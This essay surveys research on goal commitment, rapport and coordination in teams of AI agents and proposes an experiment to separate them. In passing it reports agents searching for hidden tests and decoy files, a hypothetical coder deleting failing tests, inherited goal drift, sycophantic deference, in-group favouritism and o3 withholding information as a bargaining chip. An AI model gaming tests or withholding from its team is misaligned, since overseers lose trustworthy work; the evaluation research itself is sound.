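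Newer models are better at resisting direct pressure to abandon a goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a simulated stock market, and most of the recent models kept to that goal despite attempts to divert them. But when the researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, many of the stronger models continued the drift instead of correcting it.

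Both studies tested individual agents rather than teams, but team members may often have to take over another agent's history. If a weak coder has been deleting failing tests, a stronger coder that takes over its files and messages might keep deleting them. An agent that passes a test of commitment on its own could therefore still fail after a handover, so evaluators should test it in both situations.

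Persistence is not always good, however. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' inability to stick to a goal for long currently limits the harm they could do through deception. Even with a harmless goal, a joint commitment should end once everyone knows that the goal has become pointless. A good test would include some runs where the wholesaler cancels the order halfway through and tells only the second coder. A committed coder would pass on the news and stop work, so one that silently finished the refund function should lose points.

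## Do AI agents show anything like rapport, and does it help their work?

An evaluator can use a transcript to measure how politely agents write, how often they praise each other, whether they reuse a partner's wording, whom they give way to and whether they favour their own group. This doesn't require deciding whether agents have feelings, though it also can't show whether one agent likes another. Researchers have begun taking these measurements, and their results suggest that friendlier agents seldom do better work and sometimes do worse.

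### Tone and praise

One way to score tone is to have a judge model label what each message does. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, had GPT-4o mini label parts of messages as questions, disagreements, suggestions or acknowledgments, which accept something a teammate has contributed. They then calculated

φ = (questions + disagreements + suggestions) / (all four added together)

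If the invoicing team's messages contain 5 questions, 5 disagreements, 12 suggestions and 18 acknowledgments, φ is 22/40, or .55. A judge model from another developer agreed with GPT-4o mini about acknowledgments 90% of the time.

An acknowledgment isn't necessarily warm, though. "Got it" counts as much as "Brilliant work!", so an evaluator measuring rapport would need separate labels for thanks and compliments.

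Keluskar and colleagues used these labels in an experiment on personality. Prompts described every agent in some teams as very kind, warm and sympathetic, and the agents in other teams as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic. Teams of three wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs negotiated the price of a product. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, all well behind today's best models.

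Prompting agents to be kinder made no significant difference in coding or research. Claude's coding teams averaged 17.5 milestones, up from 12.1, but the other three models' teams reached slightly fewer than usual. Claude's improvement may have had little to do with kindness, because its average also rose when the prompt made the agents careless (14.7) or curious (16.0).

Kindness helped AI buyers and sellers reach deals. It raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 37% to 71% for pairs running on GPT-4o, and from 31% to 60% for Claude pairs (though another of the study's tables gives Claude's usual rate as 40%). But a deal isn't always a success, because the buyer and seller want different prices and a kind seller may just be selling too cheaply.

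Hostility had larger effects. GPT-4o's research teams reached 3.5 milestones instead of 10.5, and Grok-3's and DeepSeek's reached 30% and 40% fewer. In coding, only Grok-3's teams got significantly worse. Although one Claude coder called its teammate an "incompetent fool", Claude's teams maintained their performance in both research and coding.

Keluskar and colleagues suggest that coding tasks protect a team from the effects of hostility among its agents, because a program has to obey the rules of its language whatever the agents said while writing it. Their ratings of code quality only weakly support this. Even the ordinary teams averaged between 1.0 and 1.7 on a scale of 1 to 5, so hostility could hardly have lowered the scores.

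The hostile prompt also described the agents as uncooperative and selfish, so it targeted commitment as well as rapport. A milder prompt came closer to the invoicing team that was committed but not warm. It called the agents direct, candid, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. Less diplomacy apparently harms some models' work more than others'. With the milder prompt, GPT-4o's research teams recovered to 8.9 milestones and Claude's rose to 12.8, but Grok-3's and DeepSeek's stayed well below their usual level.

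*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) isolates politeness better because it keeps the meaning of each message the same. The researchers replayed social-deduction games, in which players try to work out who is secretly against them, with some messages reworded. They also resampled the agents' choices without the rewording to measure how much those choices varied anyway. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no effect on the agents' votes or night-time moves remained.

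Research on how users' politeness affects a single model has produced less consistent results. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found small differences in accuracy, most not statistically significant. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect depends on the language and the model, with a range of 11.5% between tones for Llama. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that tone and performance have no stable relationship.

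### Friendly talk off the task

Agents can also be so sociable that they stop talking about work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that AI agents ran in the company's offices. The shopkeeper, Claudius, had a manager called Seymour Cash, and the two discussed strategy in their own message channel. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been chatting all night, congratulating each other on their achievements and drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence".

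Cash was also an indulgent manager. It approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop did start to make money, though perhaps despite Cash's management.

Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. That could explain Cash's leniency without any special bond with Claudius, since it was customers who benefited. It is also unclear whether the chats hurt the agents' work. An agent with no customers at three in the morning may lose nothing by talking except the money spent on tokens. More forceful prompting eventually stopped the rambling.

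An evaluator can measure off-task sociability as the share of messages that neither advance the work nor tell anyone something they need to know. Scoring idle periods separately makes sense because, in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, the agent that kept congratulating its teammate had no subtasks left to do.

### Picking up a partner's words

People who work together repeatedly often settle on their own names for things. Counting the words that two agents share isn't enough to show that they have done the same, since any two coding agents working on refunds will both write "refund". The evaluator also needs to know how many words they would share if they had never worked together.

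Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* using a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the other has to find it on a board of 20 pieces. Human partners soon replace a long description with a short name, such as "the dinosaur". The researchers compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of agents running on GPT-5. They also created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two real pairs who had described the same shape at a similar stage of the game. The players in an artificial pair both knew the shape but had no history with each other.

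In real human pairs, about one turn in five contained shared wording, while in artificial pairs hardly any did. For agents, the average share was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones. Agents wrote about 59 tokens per turn, compared with 7 for people, so some overlap was almost inevitable. With scores this close to 100%, the measure could also miss adaptation that did happen.

The length of the descriptions is better evidence. Late in the game, people used only about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The game didn't reward short descriptions, so agents might shorten theirs more if it did.

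The agents still picked the right shape in 95% of rounds, so they could do the task without adapting to each other. But their success rate fell as the game went on, while people succeeded in 99.8% of rounds overall.

### Giving way to a partner

If the reviewer in the invoicing team approves a coder's change without checking it, the reviewer may be deferring to that coder. An evaluator can measure deference by counting how often an agent gives way when it is right and its partner is wrong.

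Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied this kind of sycophancy in debates. Two or three agents answered multiple-choice questions, read each other's reasoning and could change their answers over five rounds. The agents ran on Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Their main measure is the percentage of debates that did not end with every agent right, counting only debates in which the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. On common-sense questions, this was 82% for pairs of Qwen agents and 86% for pairs of Llama agents. Teams of three did better, at between 43% and 52%. Two Qwen agents answered 83.6% of the questions correctly after debating, slightly worse than the 85.5% for one Qwen agent alone.

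These failure rates include debates in which the agents were still arguing at the end, so they overstate how often agents gave in. Yao and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 mini rate each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (a pure echo of the others). Agents with higher ratings abandoned correct answers more often, with a correlation of .902. That is very high, but the two measures partly count the same changes of mind, because Yao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to look for agents that had changed their answers to match the others.

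The researchers also changed how agreeable the agents were, using eight prompts that ranged from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Pairs of Qwen agents were least accurate when both were peacemakers, at 82.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best combination. When a Qwen agent debated a Llama agent, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest with two troublemakers. On a harder set of questions, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points. The best and worst of several dozen combinations would differ somewhat by chance, so the real effect is probably smaller.

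Yao and colleagues recommend mixing peacemakers with troublemakers. This seems sensible because an agent that never gives way can't benefit when its partner has the better answer.

A score averaged over an agent's partners measures how agreeable the agent is in general. To detect rapport, an evaluator would have to compare how the agent treats different partners. For example, a reviewer agent working with two coders shows rapport only if it defers to one more than the other when both are equally wrong.

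### Favouring one's own group

Closeness within part of a team can make the whole team work worse. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents agree on a leader or on which members to remove. The agents ran on up to five model families, such as Qwen and Gemma. In some runs, each agent could see a label naming every other agent's family.

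Each round, every agent voted and sent its vote with a short message to two others. For each sender and recipient, the researchers calculated how often the recipient's next vote matched the one it had received. They concluded that a group had factions if these matches were more common between agents with the same label than between agents with different labels, and if clusters of agreeing agents also corresponded to the labels.

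Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without. They followed the labels even when the researchers shuffled the labels so that every agent had the wrong one. Factions also formed when the labels were colours. On average, groups with accurate family labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, and their success rate was 81% instead of 96%.

The agents may have used the labels to reach agreement rather than to favour their own kind. When there is no good reason to prefer one candidate, a label is an obvious thing to agree on, though a group can get stuck if each faction backs someone different. Labels also did harm when there was a correct answer to find. In another experiment, each group elected a leader, whose answer to a difficult science question counted as the group's, and labelled groups were right about 10% less often. Hiding the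 labels from the agents avoids the problem, and the controlling program can still keep a record of them.

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of a group label from the effect of shared history. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups spent ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. Each agent then divided ten more points and could keep some for itself. Chen scored favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other.

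A label alone produced about 2 points of favouritism when the giver lost something by giving. Shared history added roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models in the study. The size of the effect depended on how the prompt was worded, and in some weaker models it disappeared when the wording changed.

Chen tested why history mattered by writing histories for the agents to read. Favouritism nearly vanished when the history showed everyone sharing equally. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all fifteen models did the same. The agents seem to have copied the behaviour they read about rather than acted out of loyalty.

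A model that seems fair can still favour its own group. In ordinary runs, GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but after reading a history in which both groups favoured themselves, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 favoured its own group by only 0.8 points after reading such a history.

Agents' statements about their group did not reliably predict their actions. In one test, another group mistreated the agent's group, and the agent could join a neutral third group. No GPT-6 Astra agent said it would leave, but every one gave up 3 of its 10 points to do so when offered that choice. Rapport scores should therefore rely more on choices that require agents to give something up than on declarations of loyalty.

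These games were about sharing points, so they don't show how favouritism affects joint work. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) suggests that favouritism might do damage by leading agents to ignore good information because it comes from outside their group.

### Warmth without friendliness

One method, Explicit Trait Inference, seems to show that warmth does help. Agents rate their partners' warmth and competence and use the ratings to decide what to do. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), each agent after every interaction read a summary of what had happened and rated each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits, giving evidence for each rating. A program added these profiles to the agent's next prompt, with an instruction to use them to make better decisions.

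The researchers first tried the method in two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player is tempted to betray the other, even though both would do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. In the Stag Hunt, two players who hunt a stag together get 5 points each, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Either player can instead hunt a hare alone for 2 points.

A small model, Qwen3-8B, played 50 rounds at a time against a scripted opponent with fixed probabilities of cooperating and of successfully carrying out its chosen move. Without trait profiles, the model's total payoff differed from that of the best possible strategy by 65% in the Stag Hunt and 135% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trait profiles reduced these differences to 15% and 78%, which are relative reductions of 77% and 42%.

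Abdurahman and colleagues then used MultiAgentBench, a set of teamwork tasks that includes coding, research and bargaining. They report that performance improved by 3 to 29%, depending on the task and the model, but some combinations did worse. When GPT-4o mini wrote the profiles for Qwen agents, their bargaining score fell from 59.1 to 55.7. GPT-4o mini tended to rate everyone positively, which gives an agent little to act on.

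Whether any of this counts as evidence for rapport depends on what "warmth" means. The researchers define it through four traits:

- goal alignment, or attempting choices that serve the shared objective, whether or not they succeed
- collaboration, or efforts to coordinate or support mutual benefit
- trustworthiness, or keeping commitments, acting honestly and avoiding deception
- maliciousness, or intentional sabotage of the group's progress, which counts against warmth

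The list doesn't include friendliness, politeness or praise. Goal alignment and trustworthiness are very close to goal commitment, and sabotage is its opposite. A coding agent that writes only "Refund rounding wrong. Fixing." and then fixes it could get the highest rating for warmth, while one that sends compliments but deletes the failing test should get a low rating. In the two games, warmth was the probability that the scripted opponent would cooperate, and the opponent couldn't send friendly messages.

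The improvements are therefore evidence that agents benefit from tracking which partners are committed and capable, but they don't show that agents benefit from getting on well. The profiles also combined warmth and competence, so the main results can't show how much each contributed.

Profiles like these could help measure goal commitment. In Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the others, agents rated the honest villagers 0.75 points higher for trustworthiness than the werewolves on a scale of 1 to 7. The difference is modest, but the werewolves were trying to hide their role.

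### How rapport might still help

Few studies test rapport directly. Keluskar and colleagues come closest, because they prompted cooperative teams to be friendlier and measured their work. However, they used older models that were already agreeable. In GPT-4o's coding teams, acknowledgments made up 56% of labelled messages without a personality prompt and 58% with a prompt to be kind, so the prompt hardly changed how the teams communicated. Friendliness could still help teams that start out colder.

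The most plausible benefit is that friendly agents may pass on information more reliably. When the first coder replies "Thanks, I'll use your refund function", the second learns that its message arrived and what will happen next. Such replies might have prevented some failures in *CooperBench*, where agents often ignored work that their partners had clearly explained. Keluskar and colleagues likewise suggest that hostile research teams did badly because their members rarely acknowledged each other's proposals and so never settled on a shared direction. But the second coder would learn just as much from "Received. Will use your refund function."

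Rapport may also help a team recover after one agent has wronged another. Chen had two members of an agent's own group mistreat it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Afterwards, either the two apologised, they returned the points they had taken, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them, or the two did nothing. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra favoured their own group by 2.3 points if the two had done nothing, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand.

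An apology helped, but a reprimand from the group helped more. Among the stronger models, offenders still got almost none of the points after either one. If the same pattern holds for joint work, an apology from the coder who deleted a failing test would help the invoicing team less than a message from the reviewer telling everyone that deleting tests is unacceptable.

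## What do current tests of AI teamwork measure?

Researchers mostly design tests of agent teamwork to measure whether a team finishes its job and how well it organises the work. The scores may also unintentionally reflect goal commitment or rapport. To find out, we need to look at what raises or lowers each score.

### Rating messages and plans

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested agent teams on six kinds of job. In four, the agents shared a goal: writing a research proposal, building structures in the video game Minecraft, diagnosing database faults, or writing software. In the other two, bargaining and Werewolf, agents had conflicting goals.

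Each team got a task score for its finished work and a separate score for progress. For progress, a language model checked which milestones the team had reached and which agents had contributed to each. The formula is

progress = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

where N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones, and n₁ is the number of milestones that agent 1 contributed to.

This formula penalises teams that divide their work cleanly. Suppose the four agents in the invoicing team reach all ten of their milestones. The team scores 10/40, or .25, if one agent is responsible for each milestone, and 1 if all four contribute to every milestone. For research proposals, the model's instructions also limited credit to three agents per milestone, so a team of seven could never score above 3/7, or about .43. Zhu and colleagues found that progress scores fell as teams grew from one agent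 to seven. They attribute this to the difficulty of more complex collaboration, but the way the score is calculated probably explains at least part of the fall.

The coordination score comes from a judge model, which rates communication and planning from 1 to 5:

coordination = 20 × (communication + planning) / 2

A team that scores 4 for communication and 3 for planning gets a combined score of 70. A team that sends no messages gets zero for communication, even if its members coordinate perfectly through shared files.

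The judge rates communication from the agents' messages and the results of their work. The criteria are whether the messages were clear, suited the agents' roles and "social relationships", and helped the task along. These relationships are assigned, such as one agent supervising another, and don't depend on whether the agents like each other. The judge rates planning on how clearly the team assigned jobs, how sensibly it shared out the work, and whether the plans led to progress. Some of these criteria overlap with performance, much like the task cohesion questions that asked people whether their team had succeeded.

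Even so, the coordination score was a poor guide to results. In Minecraft, teams running on Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on coordination, at 75, and lowest on the task, at 0.21 out of 100. They lacked skill, as the game could carry out fewer than half of the commands they wrote. In coding and database work, the model with the best task score had the lowest coordination score. The comparison covered only five models, all well behind today's best, so the rankings could easily differ with other models.

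Zhu and colleagues compared the judge with human raters only on Werewolf. The raters ranked GPT-4o mini third of the five models for communication, while the judge ranked it joint last.

Friendliness has no separate rating. In one Minecraft run, an agent looking for sandstone thanked its partner for a suggestion, and then both kept repeating "Let's work together to gather the materials" without adding anything to the plan. Zhu and colleagues rightly present this as an example of bad communication, but a rapport score would also have shown that the agents were pleasant to each other.

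### Ten agents who can't talk

Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* measures coordination without a judge, in a game where the agents exchange no messages. Ten agents each guess a whole number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

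Suppose the target is 50 and ten agents each guess 6. The total is 60, which is too high. If they all drop to 4, the total is 40, which is too low, and the group may swing back and forth indefinitely. If five agents drop to 4 and five stay at 6, they hit the target. The agents therefore need to react differently to the same feedback, without being able to agree on who does what.

Riedl tested for *synergy*, which is information that several things carry together but none carries alone. For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, you need to know the positions of both switches to tell whether the light is on. The opposite is redundancy, as when two clocks show the same time and the second adds no information.

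For two agents, Riedl divided the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic

The state of the staircase light, on or off, is one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and all of it is synergistic. To apply this to the game, Riedl measured how far each guess was from an equal share of the target and classified each distance as high or low. He then compared the results with shuffled data, since shuffling would remove any real coordination between the agents.

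The main experiment used GPT-4.1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. Agents in the first condition received only the rules. Agents in the second also received a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. Agents in the third received a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

All three conditions showed more synergy than expected by chance, but only when Riedl pooled the groups. A related test measured whether a group's total error predicted its next error better than the individual guesses did. Only about 3.5% of groups passed individually, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the test can't reliably identify which teams are coordinating.

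Personas made the agents differ more consistently, for example in who tended to guess high. Adding the instruction to think about others strengthened these differences. The guesses of any three agents helped predict the group's next error only when this instruction was added. However, success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

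Riedl interprets redundancy as alignment on a shared goal. Redundancy here means only that the agents' guesses carry overlapping information, so it doesn't measure commitment to that goal. Every agent had the same goal and no reason to abandon it, so the game provides no way to tell committed agents from uncommitted ones.

The game does show that agents can coordinate with no channel for rapport, since they can't thank, flatter or favour a partner they know nothing about. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), two agents cooking in a shared kitchen also delivered a dish in almost every run when the researchers removed the only action that let one address the other. The task was fairly easy because both agents knew the whole recipe and could reach every work station. Rapport might still help agents that can talk.

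### The cost of splitting information

Some of what looks like poor teamwork may just be inability to do the task. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two by comparing a pair of agents with one agent that has all the pair's information. They used 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, seating plans and questions about networks. Most models could solve these fairly well alone. Two copies of a model each received part of a puzzle and exchanged messages until one ended the conversation. A program scored their answer from 0 to 1.

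The formula is

collaboration tax = average score of one agent with all the information − average score of the pair

Each average covers 50 runs. If an agent working alone averages .90 on a set of mazes and pairs average .60, the tax is the difference, .30, or a third of the solo score. The solo agent gets one chance to revise its answer, because the agents in a pair can improve theirs as they talk.

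In one of the failures, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost points because they coordinated poorly, though both worked on the problem throughout. They had to find a route across a seven-by-seven street map, and only one of them could see the walls. That agent wrote out a "combined map" before its partner had shared any details, and swapped the rows and columns, so that a wall in row 3, column 1 ended up in row 1, column 3. The partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, which it couldn't see, and they agreed on a route based on the wrong wall positions.

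Another failure is harder to classify. In a maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggested moving one square to the right and asked what its partner could see. The partner repeated the move without answering the question. The first agent agreed and asked again, and the partner ended the conversation. The pair scored .083. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure to combine information, but it could also be a lack of persistence, which would make it a failure of goal commitment. The tax includes both failures without distinguishing them.

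When working in pairs, all eleven models lost most on spatial puzzles, such as mazes, and least on constraint puzzles, such as seating plans. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score. Comparing pairs with solo agents therefore controls for much of the effect of puzzle-solving skill, but not for the skill of solving a puzzle through conversation. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles.

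Sun and colleagues then added four instructions to the prompt. Agents had to state only facts that came from one of the two views, ask for missing facts, write out the combined information before deciding, and rework their partner's answer before accepting it. Together, these instructions raised the pairs' average score by .079 and removed about 38% of the tax. The first three alone removed only about 10%, though both estimates have a margin of error of around 14 percentage points.

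The benefit of reworking answers suggests that deference may also account for some of the tax. An agent that accepts a wrong route without checking it might be careless, or it might be giving way to its partner, as the agents did in Yao and colleagues' debates. The instruction to rework answers would help in either case, so the improvement doesn't show which was the problem.

*CollabSim* (2026) measures shared understanding more directly. It asks agents during a job about the state of the task, their partner's intentions and their own plan, and scores how well their answers match. Matching answers are useful evidence of coordination, but they don't show commitment to the task, because two coders could agree completely that the refunds are unfinished and that neither intends to finish them.

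### Tracking messages and files

Counting what agents send and read doesn't require interpreting their answers. *When Agents Coordinate* (Destefanis and Aste, 2026) represents 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents as networks. The points in each network are agents and files, and every message, file write or file read is a timed link between two of them. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers gave the agents two main jobs. In one, they divided the specification for an order-processing program among the agents, who had to piece it together. In the other, each agent wrote consecutive steps of a longer program and had to agree with its neighbours on how the steps would connect.

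On the divided specification, teams of two sent an average of 6.1 messages, teams of four sent 28.5 and teams of eight sent 71.3. A team of eight has 56 possible sender-recipient pairs, so it sent only about 1.3 messages per pair, compared with about three in a team of two. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time, mostly early in the run. Sixteen agents working on a longer program sent no more messages in total than eight, because they switched to addressing the whole team at once.

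The network records who sent a message, to whom, when and how long it was, but not what it said, so a compliment looks the same as a question. A large number of messages may therefore reflect something other than rapport or enthusiasm for the job. In the teams of eight, the four agents with no part of the specification sent 62% of the messages. Destefanis and Aste explain that an agent with no information has to ask the others for everything.

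A quiet team isn't necessarily badly coordinated either. When the researchers required teams of eight to coordinate through shared files, the agents generated about 42% less text on the divided specification but about 10% more on the job with consecutive steps, where they were already passing their work along in files. Telling one agent it was the coordinator didn't make it the centre of the team's communication or reliably improve the results.

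One of the longer jobs was to write an invoicing program with eight steps. Teams of two and four completed it in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, in which each agent wrote one step, failed all ten runs because they never settled whether to round figures at every step or once at the end, though they discussed it every time. The agent calculating the tax and the agent formatting the invoice had to round in compatible ways. More enthusiasm or kindness would not obviously have helped, but making one agent responsible for the rounding rule might have.

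Destefanis and Aste also found that agents searched for the hidden tests that determined whether each program passed, although no prompt had told them to. This behavior bears on goal commitment. The researchers repeated some of the experiments with the real tests out of reach and decoy files in their place. Agents tried to read the hidden material in about four fifths of these 244 runs.

Whether hunting for the answers shows weak commitment depends on the goal. An agent that does this may be fully committed to passing the tests but not at all committed to writing a program that works for the customer. A network of file reads can reveal the behaviour, but an evaluator still has to decide which goal the agent was supposed to pursue and whether it knew that looking was forbidden.

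### Successful but wasteful teams

Two agents can finish a job while getting in each other's way. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) studies this using *Collab-Overcooked* (2025), a cooking test in which two agents have different abilities and must exchange requests and ingredients. The 2026 paper adds kitchens in which either agent could complete the dish alone, but working together would be faster.

The evaluation follows the record of each run and looks for four things:

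- redundancy, meaning actions that add nothing
- timely response, or how promptly an agent acts on its partner's requests
- useful signalling, or whether messages lead to something helpful
- robustness to a change of partner

Across three families of models, teams that usually succeeded still repeated actions, left requests unanswered or answered them late, and needed corrections from the program that checked their moves. Prompts that made agents reason about their partner's thinking improved some measures but didn't reliably solve these problems.

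An agent that doesn't answer a request may be weakly committed, but it may also have misunderstood the request or had a more urgent job. The kitchens where help is optional are a promising place to look for commitment, because an agent there can make the dish alone, so necessity can't be its only reason for helping. A test of commitment would also need to give the agent something else it might prefer to do.

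Tests that change an agent's partner come closest to measuring rapport, which can involve treating one partner differently from another. *Beyond Task Success* found that results depended strongly on which models filled which roles. That doesn't establish rapport, since a cook may work faster with one partner only because that partner chops faster. To test for rapport, an evaluator would need partners with the same abilities but different histories with the cook.

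### The closest test of commitment

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) comes closest to measuring commitment separately from skill. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. A public list showed which agent held each piece. Agents could request and send information for free, and were told to maximise the group's total revenue. Over 20 rounds, a simple program that always requested information, shared it and submitted tasks completed about 204 tasks.

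The researchers then automated half of the exchange. In one condition, a program made all the requests, so an agent's main choice was whether to send what others needed. In another, a program answered every request, so agents only had to ask for the right information and submit their work. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
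|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 94.9% when it didn't depend on other copies sharing information. Its private reasoning suggests that it deliberately withheld information. About 39% of its recorded thoughts included explicit withholding or bargaining, and one described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". When the researchers gave agents a small bonus for sharing, o3's output nearly tripled. The bonus didn't necessarily make o3 more committed to the group's goal, because it gave each agent a selfish reason to share.

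The results for o3-mini are less convincing. With nothing automated, it answered about 95% of requests truthfully, so it was generally willing to help. Yet its output fell by two thirds when a program made the requests, which should have made the job easier. It may have received more automatic requests than it could handle. If so, the condition meant to isolate cooperation also measures how well a model handles many requests.

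The agents also lost nothing by sharing and had no competing goal. Yadav and colleagues therefore measured whether agents help when they have no reason not to. This is only part of goal commitment, because an agent that passes this test could still abandon the goal under pressure.

Some of the games Kumar and colleagues used do involve temptation. The researchers also had the same models analyse data and write scientific reports in teams. Models that put more effort into the weak-link game wrote more accurate reports, even after the researchers controlled for general ability. This suggests that cooperativeness is partly separate from skill. But refusing to take points from a shared fund is different from keeping a promise to fix refunds, so the games are better for choosing models than for measuring a particular team's commitment.

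### The closest test of rapport

*SOTOPIA* (2023) evaluates agents in social situations. People or a judge model rate each agent on seven qualities, with separate scores for relationships and goals. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes the relationship score as a scale from −5 to 5 for how much an interaction improves bonds such as friendship. The goal score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how far an agent achieves its social goals. The goal score doesn't measure commitment, since an agent can try hard and fail, and its partner may not share its goal.

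The overall score averages all seven, so like any single teamwork score, it can hide a trade-off between relationships and goals. *Enhancing Social Intelligence* focuses on the goal and overall scores, so researchers may make little use of a separate relationship score even when they have one.

The relationship score may not be very separate in practice either. *SocialGym* (2026) used a judge model to apply the seven ratings to 4,588 runs of various games. In the competitive games, the ten models' average overall ratings correlated at .98 with a ranking based on their wins. Without the goal rating, the correlation was still .95. The judge could see who had won, so it may have given winners higher marks for everything. Better models may also be better at most of what it rated. Both correlations combine several ratings, so they don't show how closely the relationship score alone followed winning.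 An evaluator should check that before using the score to measure rapport.

Wang and colleagues use a comparison with artificial pairs to separate partner-specific behaviour from the demands of the task more carefully, but the comparison covers only the wording that partners share.

None of these tests isolates goal commitment or rapport. In the table, "main" marks what a test mainly measures, and "mixed in" marks something that can affect the result but has no separate score.

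| Instrument | Goal commitment | Rapport | Coordination | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination score (Zhu and colleagues) | Mixed in | No | Main | Mixed in |
| Synergy test (Riedl) | No | No | Main | Mixed in |
| Collaboration tax (Sun and colleagues) | Mixed in | Mixed in, as deference | Main | Mixed in |
| Message and file network (Destefanis and Aste) | Mixed in | No | Main | Mixed in |
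| Cooking record (*Beyond Task Success*) | Mixed in | Mixed in | Main | Mixed in |
| Automated requests (Yadav and colleagues) | Main, without temptation | No | Mixed in | Mixed in |
| Relationship score (*SOTOPIA*) | No | Main | No | Mixed in |

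## How could one experiment measure goal commitment and rapport separately?

Researchers could separate goal commitment from rapport with existing methods. They could run an experiment that deliberately changes commitment and rapport, to see whether each can change without the other. They could also measure both in ordinary teams, to see whether they usually rise and fall together.

The experiment can use the invoicing team again. In half of the runs, one agent privately learns that it can earn credit for something other than the invoices, such as each page of documentation it writes. The researchers then split the runs with this private goal, and those without it, in half again. In one half, the agents write warmly and have a record of working together. In the other, they send terse, structured messages and have no shared past. This gives four kinds of team, all running on the same models.

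If commitment and rapport are separate, the private goal should lower commitment with little effect on rapport, and warmth should raise rapport with little effect on commitment. If the warm teams are also more committed, either rapport strengthens commitment or the measures don't distinguish the two.

### Tempting one agent

The private goal has to be tempting enough that some agents give in and others don't. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, shows how to adjust the temptation. Each of two agents had to choose from a list of options, one of which was secretly unsafe. Only its partner could find out which one, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of 0.35 points. The team's success was always worth 1 point in total, but Malenfant varied how much of that point went to the agent deciding whether to help. A purely selfish agent should help only if

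its share of the team's point > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, it should help if its share is above 0.45.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched between helping and not helping very close to these thresholds. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the decisions where it would lose more than it gained by helping, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 98%. Both models could correctly identify the choice with the higher payoff, so they hadn't misunderstood the game. The invoicing experiment needs the same check, because an agent can appear to resist a temptation that it didn't understand.

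The private note should describe the credit without telling the agent to pursue it. Otherwise, an agent that neglects refunds to write documentation may only be following instructions. Agents without a private goal should get a harmless note of the same length, so that the teams don't also differ in how much they read.

The private goal should also go to a different role in each run. When Keluskar and colleagues put one disagreeable agent in GPT-4o research teams, the teams reached 9.7 milestones with that agent in the first position but only 4.2 with it in the second. Effects like this can be hard to detect in a few runs. In *Even More Deception* (2026), one self-interested player lowered its team's win rate in a social-deduction game by 13.75% on average, but the drop was statistically significant for only a few combinations of model and role.

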